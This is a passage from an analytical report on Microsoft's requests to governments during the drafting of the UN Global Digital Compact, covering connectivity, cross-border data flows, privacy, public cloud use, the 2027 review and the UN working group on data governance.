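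No Microsoft comment on how the dialogue should work has been found. At the AI for Good summit in July 2026, the company's responsible AI leaders talked about sovereignty instead. According to *Microsoft promotes AI sovereignty through local data* (Chang, 2026), they described it as putting local languages, culture and values into AI, not building separate national systems. Governments had supported diverse languages and locally generated data in paragraph 53 of the Compact. Microsoft's version of sovereignty also lets countries keep buying from a large American supplier, and Chang notes that customers are asking how much control they retain when they do.

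### How wide should the 2027 review be?

Governments will review the Compact at a high-level meeting during the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. Diplomats appointed by the Assembly's president are to settle the arrangements, and the scope of the review is open to debate.

In *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, Schoemaker (2026) argues for a wide review of the Compact. He heads digital work at a research centre of the United Nations University, so he is not a neutral observer of the UN's role. He argues that many of the arrangements that now shape AI are clubs that choose their own members, from the G7's code of conduct to the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China and 28 other countries founded in Shanghai in July 2026. A wide review would let every country affected by these arrangements assess them together, whereas he expects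 a review limited to progress on the Compact's own paragraphs to be "accurate, uncontested and irrelevant".

One argument for the narrow version is that governments agreed to review the Compact, and members of other bodies may not accept an assessment by countries that never joined them. A review of everything could also leave little time to ask whether governments had kept their own promises. But United Nations revision 2 said the purpose was to identify new opportunities and challenges as well as assess progress, so the drafting history supports a somewhat wider reading.

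Schoemaker wants the UN to help separately built arrangements work together, and does not propose another institution. He notes that the co-chairs of the July dialogue made interoperability a central theme in their summary. Microsoft made a similar request in 2023, but it was mainly concerned with systems that cross borders, while he focuses on countries with little bargaining power. He also suggests that governments peer-review each other's digital policies and that the UN pay for poorer delegations to take part. Microsoft asked for neither in its two papers, and it has no known position on the scope of the review.

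## What did Microsoft want on connectivity and data, and what was agreed?

Governments agreed with most of Microsoft's aims on connectivity and data but adopted few of the legal changes it proposed. They promised to connect everyone to the internet without making access a human right. They recognised the benefits of moving data between countries but left each government free to restrict it. They gave the harder questions to a working group that was still preparing its report in September 2026. Microsoft also pledged to extend internet coverage to 250 million people by the end of 2025 and, by its own count, did so.

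### Internet access as a human right

In April 2023 Microsoft asked governments to treat affordable access to meaningful connectivity as "a fundamental human right". It compared broadband to electricity and cited UN figures showing that 2.7 billion people, a third of the world's population, were offline in 2022. Another 770 million had no electricity, so a new network alone would not get them online.

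A right to internet access is stronger than a target because a person without access would have a complaint against the state and in some countries could take it to court. A government that misses a target can set another one. Governments would also have to decide what the right includes, such as a device, a minimum speed or free service for people who can't pay. Microsoft did not say who would owe the duty or pay for it. Under human rights law, the duty would fall mainly on governments, while companies that sell online services would gain customers.

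The United Nations' zero draft already included a commitment to connect everyone but did not mention a right to be connected, and governments did not add one later. ITU News' *Microsoft* (2025), a short profile of the company's Airband programme, does use Microsoft's phrase to describe the programme's purpose.

Microsoft also supported the UN's existing targets for 2030, which include connecting every household and school and getting as many women as men online. Governments agreed to connect all schools and added hospitals. The zero draft proposed speeds of at least 10 megabits per second everywhere, and a basic subscription costing less than 2% of the average income of the poorest 40% of a country's people. The final text omits both figures and refers only to sufficient speeds and affordable rates, which will make it harder to judge in 2030 whether governments kept their promise.

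Microsoft's remaining request was for rules that let companies build networks with a "hybrid mix of technologies", including fibre, fixed wireless, satellites and unused television frequencies. A mix is practical because fibre is cheap per person in a town but very expensive for scattered farms, where a satellite dish may be enough. The mix also suits Airband, which works through local providers that use all of these technologies. Governments mentioned satellites and local networks in paragraph 11 but did not promise to change how they license them.

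### Did Microsoft connect 250 million people?

Microsoft had promised to extend coverage to 250 million people, including 100 million in Africa. Microsoft's *Celebrating 250 million* (February 2026) reported that it had reached more than 299 million people overall and 124 million in Africa.

It is less clear how many of those people use the internet. In the Developing Telecoms interview *Microsoft on connecting 117 million Africans and what comes next*, Melanie Nakagawa, Microsoft's chief sustainability officer, said that a connected person is someone who now has reliable internet access, and that Microsoft relies on its partners to report the number. A person could meet that definition without ever going online. Nakagawa also said that one partner, the Kenyan provider Mawingu, had reached 28 million people. That is about half of Kenya's population, so it is probably the number of people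 within range of a network, not the number of customers.

Frank criticised this kind of measure in 2021, when he argued for counting users. But the 2023 pledge was explicitly about coverage, so Microsoft kept it. The company now plans to work on adoption as well, and has added the satellite company Starlink to its partners, with 450 community hubs in Kenya as an early project. Nakagawa declined to give a target for the next three years.

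### What data-localisation rules change

On data, Microsoft mainly asked for international legal frameworks that allow trusted cross-border data flows. It was worried about data-localisation laws, which require data to be stored locally.

Suppose a hospital stores its patients' scans with a cloud provider whose servers are in a neighbouring country. What the hospital can do depends on the law at home:

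- If the law allows transfers with safeguards, the hospital can keep the scans abroad as long as the provider protects them properly. It can store a backup in a third country, and a specialist overseas can open a scan to give a second opinion.
- If the law requires a local copy, the hospital can still do all of this, but it pays for storage twice.
- If the law requires all copies to stay at home, the hospital needs a provider with a local data centre or its own servers. The same flood or war could destroy both the scans and the backup. The specialist may need special permission, and the hospital can't use diagnostic software that runs only on foreign servers.

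Governments might choose the strictest version because their own courts and regulators can reach a local provider more easily and the money stays in the country. However, local storage does not fully protect the scans from foreign authorities. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can order an American provider to hand over data it controls, wherever the servers are.

Microsoft accepted that managing data flows was "an important tool" for protecting privacy and security. It wanted governments to write rules for specific risks instead of broad restrictions. One of its better arguments was that cyberattacks move quickly across borders, so defenders need to share information just as quickly. It also cited Ukraine, which changed its law shortly before the invasion of February 2022 so that ministries could move their data to the cloud, out of reach of Russian missiles.

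Microsoft has a clear commercial interest in avoiding data localisation laws. A company saves money by serving several countries from one data centre, and each such law forces it to build another or lose customers. Microsoft can cope better than most, though, because it can afford local data centres that a small foreign competitor can't.

### Privacy, police requests and open data

Microsoft asked for strong national privacy laws that were compatible with each other. People would be able to see, correct, delete and move their data, and regulators would have enough power and money to enforce the rules. Compatible laws would let the hospital's provider use one set of procedures in several countries.

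The difficulty is deciding whose rules the others would match. Schoemaker points out that the burden of adapting to a standard falls on those who did not write it. Microsoft had already said that customers everywhere should have the rights in the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, so it would have to do little more if other countries copied Europe. Under the zero draft, governments would have drawn on the GDPR, an African Union convention and the OECD's guidelines. The United Nations removed all three names in revision 1, leaving only "existing international and regional guidelines".

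Microsoft also wanted governments to request data through a transparent process that respects the rule of law and human rights. It said it challenges improper requests, in court if necessary. The zero draft came fairly close to this by requiring surveillance laws to respect privacy and due process and give people "effective recourse". From revision 1 onwards, governments promised only that such laws would comply with international law. Human rights law still protects privacy, but the shorter wording gives a company less to cite when it objects to a request.

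Open data was easier to agree on, and governments supported it in two parts of the Compact. Microsoft warned of a "data divide" in which a few companies and countries have access to most of the data behind new technology. It promised to open more data and provide tools for sharing it. Microsoft is arguably one of those companies and can use open data in its own products, but the offer is still useful to a health ministry or a small research group.

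### Whose cloud should public services use?

In its later paper on the Pact, Microsoft wrote that a country's digital public infrastructure could combine proprietary and open-source software, and that essential services were already running well on the public cloud. A public cloud belongs to a company that rents out space on its servers to many customers, and Microsoft owns one of the largest.

Microsoft's stated reasons were resilience, security and efficiency. These are real advantages, particularly for a small country whose tax office can't hire as many security experts as a large provider. But a government that builds its identity system around one supplier may find it expensive to leave, and then a fault or a price rise affects every service that depends on the system. Microsoft did not discuss this risk. It wanted room for open source as well, and in April 2023 it had promised to support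 open-source components for digital government.

Governments recognised that there are "multiple models" of digital public infrastructure, but the software they committed to developing was open source. They did not mention the public cloud.

In the same paper, Microsoft asked states to recognise cloud services as critical infrastructure and protect them from attack under international law, arguing that supplies of water, food, energy and medical care now depend on these services. The UN's existing cyber norms already tell states not to damage each other's critical infrastructure, but each state decides which of its infrastructure counts as critical. The Pact does not mention cloud services.

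### What governments agreed

The paragraph numbers below are from the Compact as the UN General Assembly adopted it. "Met" again means only that governments accepted the idea.

| Microsoft's request | What governments agreed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Connectivity as a human right | A commitment to connect everyone (10), but no right | Absent |
| All schools online by 2030 | All schools and hospitals (11) | Met |
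| All households online by 2030 | Finance to connect the remaining 2.6 billion people (11), but no household target | Partly met |
| Rules that allow a mix of technologies | Investment in networks, including satellites (11), with nothing on licensing | Partly met |
| Recognition of trusted cross-border data flows | Recognition of their potential benefits (46) | Met |
| International legal frameworks for data flows | Consultations (47) and a working group (48) | Partly met |
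| Compatible privacy laws | Support for interoperable data rules (39, 48) | Met |
| Strong privacy rights and enforcement | Consent and legal protections (39), with nothing on regulators' powers or budgets | Partly met |
| A transparent process for government access | Surveillance laws that comply with international law (31) | Partly met |
| Open data | Support for open data (17, 41) | Met |
| Room for proprietary software in public infrastructure | "Multiple models" (15), but a commitment to open source (17) | Partly met |
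| Public cloud for public services | Nothing | Absent |

### From "free flow" to a working group

The passage on data flows changed in every draft.

| Text (2024) | Aim | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, April | "Maximize data flows" and implement Data Free Flow with Trust | Consultations on how to do so |
| Revision 1, May | Enable data "to flow with trust" | Talks from 2024–25 on an international framework, with consensus by 2030 |
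| Revision 2, June | The same, while respecting "applicable legal frameworks" | Talks on looser "arrangements", starting by 2026–27 |
| Revision 3, July | The same, "to mutual benefit" | A working group, reporting by 2026–27 |
| Final text, September | As in revision 3 | As in revision 3 |

Data Free Flow with Trust is a Japanese idea from 2019 that data should cross borders freely, provided that people can trust the protections for privacy and security. If governments had kept it, they would have made free movement the starting point. The words that the United Nations added in revision 2 have the opposite effect. A localisation law is an "applicable legal framework", so a government can keep the hospital's scans in the country and still honour the Compact.

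The drafts also moved away from Microsoft's position on harmonisation, which the company had called key to resolving conflicts between national laws. Revision 2 still gave the UN a "key role" in harmonising data rules. The next draft, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), instead gave it a role in helping countries build their skills and institutions.

The Friedrich Naumann Foundation lists data flows among the subjects on which states clashed. South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, insisted in its *Comments to the Global Digital Compact Third Revision* (2024) that states must keep their ability to regulate data flows. It wanted the passage to focus on sharing practices and understanding each other's laws. Speaking for CCIA that month, Delsol (2024) welcomed the same draft for its "affirmative support" for data flows and its gradual approach to common rules.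 Both sides could find something they wanted in the draft because governments had not settled the disagreement.

Binding rules on cross-border data flows are in trade agreements instead. South Centre's *Cross-border Data Flows* compares three models and finds that agreements based on the one between the United States, Mexico and Canada restrict localisation laws the most. A clause in such an agreement is much more useful to a company in Microsoft's position than a paragraph in the Compact.

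### What the working group has done since

The working group belongs to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development. It has 27 states and 27 other members, including eight from business and eight from civil society, according to Digital Watch's *UN CSTD WG on data governance*. The non-government members, who also include academics and engineers, have as many seats as governments, which is unusual at the UN.

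At the first meeting, in May 2025, members set aside the draft terms of reference and began again. The United States argued that data governance was a matter for each country and that the group should share information and help build skills, not write universal principles. This position was awkward for American companies that wanted common international rules. In July, members agreed to work by consensus but to let the chair record disagreements in the report.

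They also divided the work into four tracks: principles, compatible data systems, sharing the benefits of data, and data flows. On data flows, 25 submissions described the problems that poorer countries face, including conflicting rules, weak infrastructure and unequal power, which can let others extract their data for little in return. Digital Watch also reports that participants used two health care case studies to examine compatibility between systems.

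The July plan scheduled the sixth meeting for April 2026, but it took place in June, with a first draft of the report on the agenda, according to UNCTAD's *6th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance*. A seventh followed on 8 and 9 September, and UNCTAD's *7th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance* lists it as part of preparing the same report. Searches turn up no finished version. The group may still be on time, since the Assembly's 81st session runs until September 2027. The finished report can only recommend rules on data flows.

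### Why matching words don't prove influence

Microsoft asked in 2023 for "trusted cross-border data flows", and the final text contains that phrase. Others were asking for the same thing, so the phrase isn't clear evidence of Microsoft's influence. In its March 2024 comments, CCIA strongly supported "safe, secure and trusted cross-border data flows", quoting the diplomats' outline. Japan had been promoting the idea for five years by then.

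Like Microsoft, CCIA wanted compatible privacy rules, but it recommended a system used by Asia-Pacific economies, while Microsoft praised the OECD's work. The two disagreed more on digital public infrastructure. Microsoft presented it as something companies could help supply. CCIA called it "ill-defined", warned that governments might use it to track citizens, and argued that the state should build such systems only where the market had demonstrably failed.

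Industry groups also supported each other. At the August 2024 session, Delsol endorsed the comments of USCIB, a business council whose board had included Frank, and of APCO, a consultancy. After the Compact was adopted, CCIA highlighted its involvement throughout the drafting and the new working group on data flows.

Microsoft's influence is even harder to isolate because it belonged to the Internet Governance Coalition. Amazon and Google were also members, and they too sell cloud services and gain when data can move freely. Microsoft's largest competitors therefore supported any request that it made in both its own paper and the coalition's joint paper.

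An unusual request from Microsoft that governments then adopted would be better evidence of influence. On connectivity and data, Microsoft differed most clearly from CCIA in asking for a human right to connectivity and for the use of the public cloud for public services, but governments adopted neither request.
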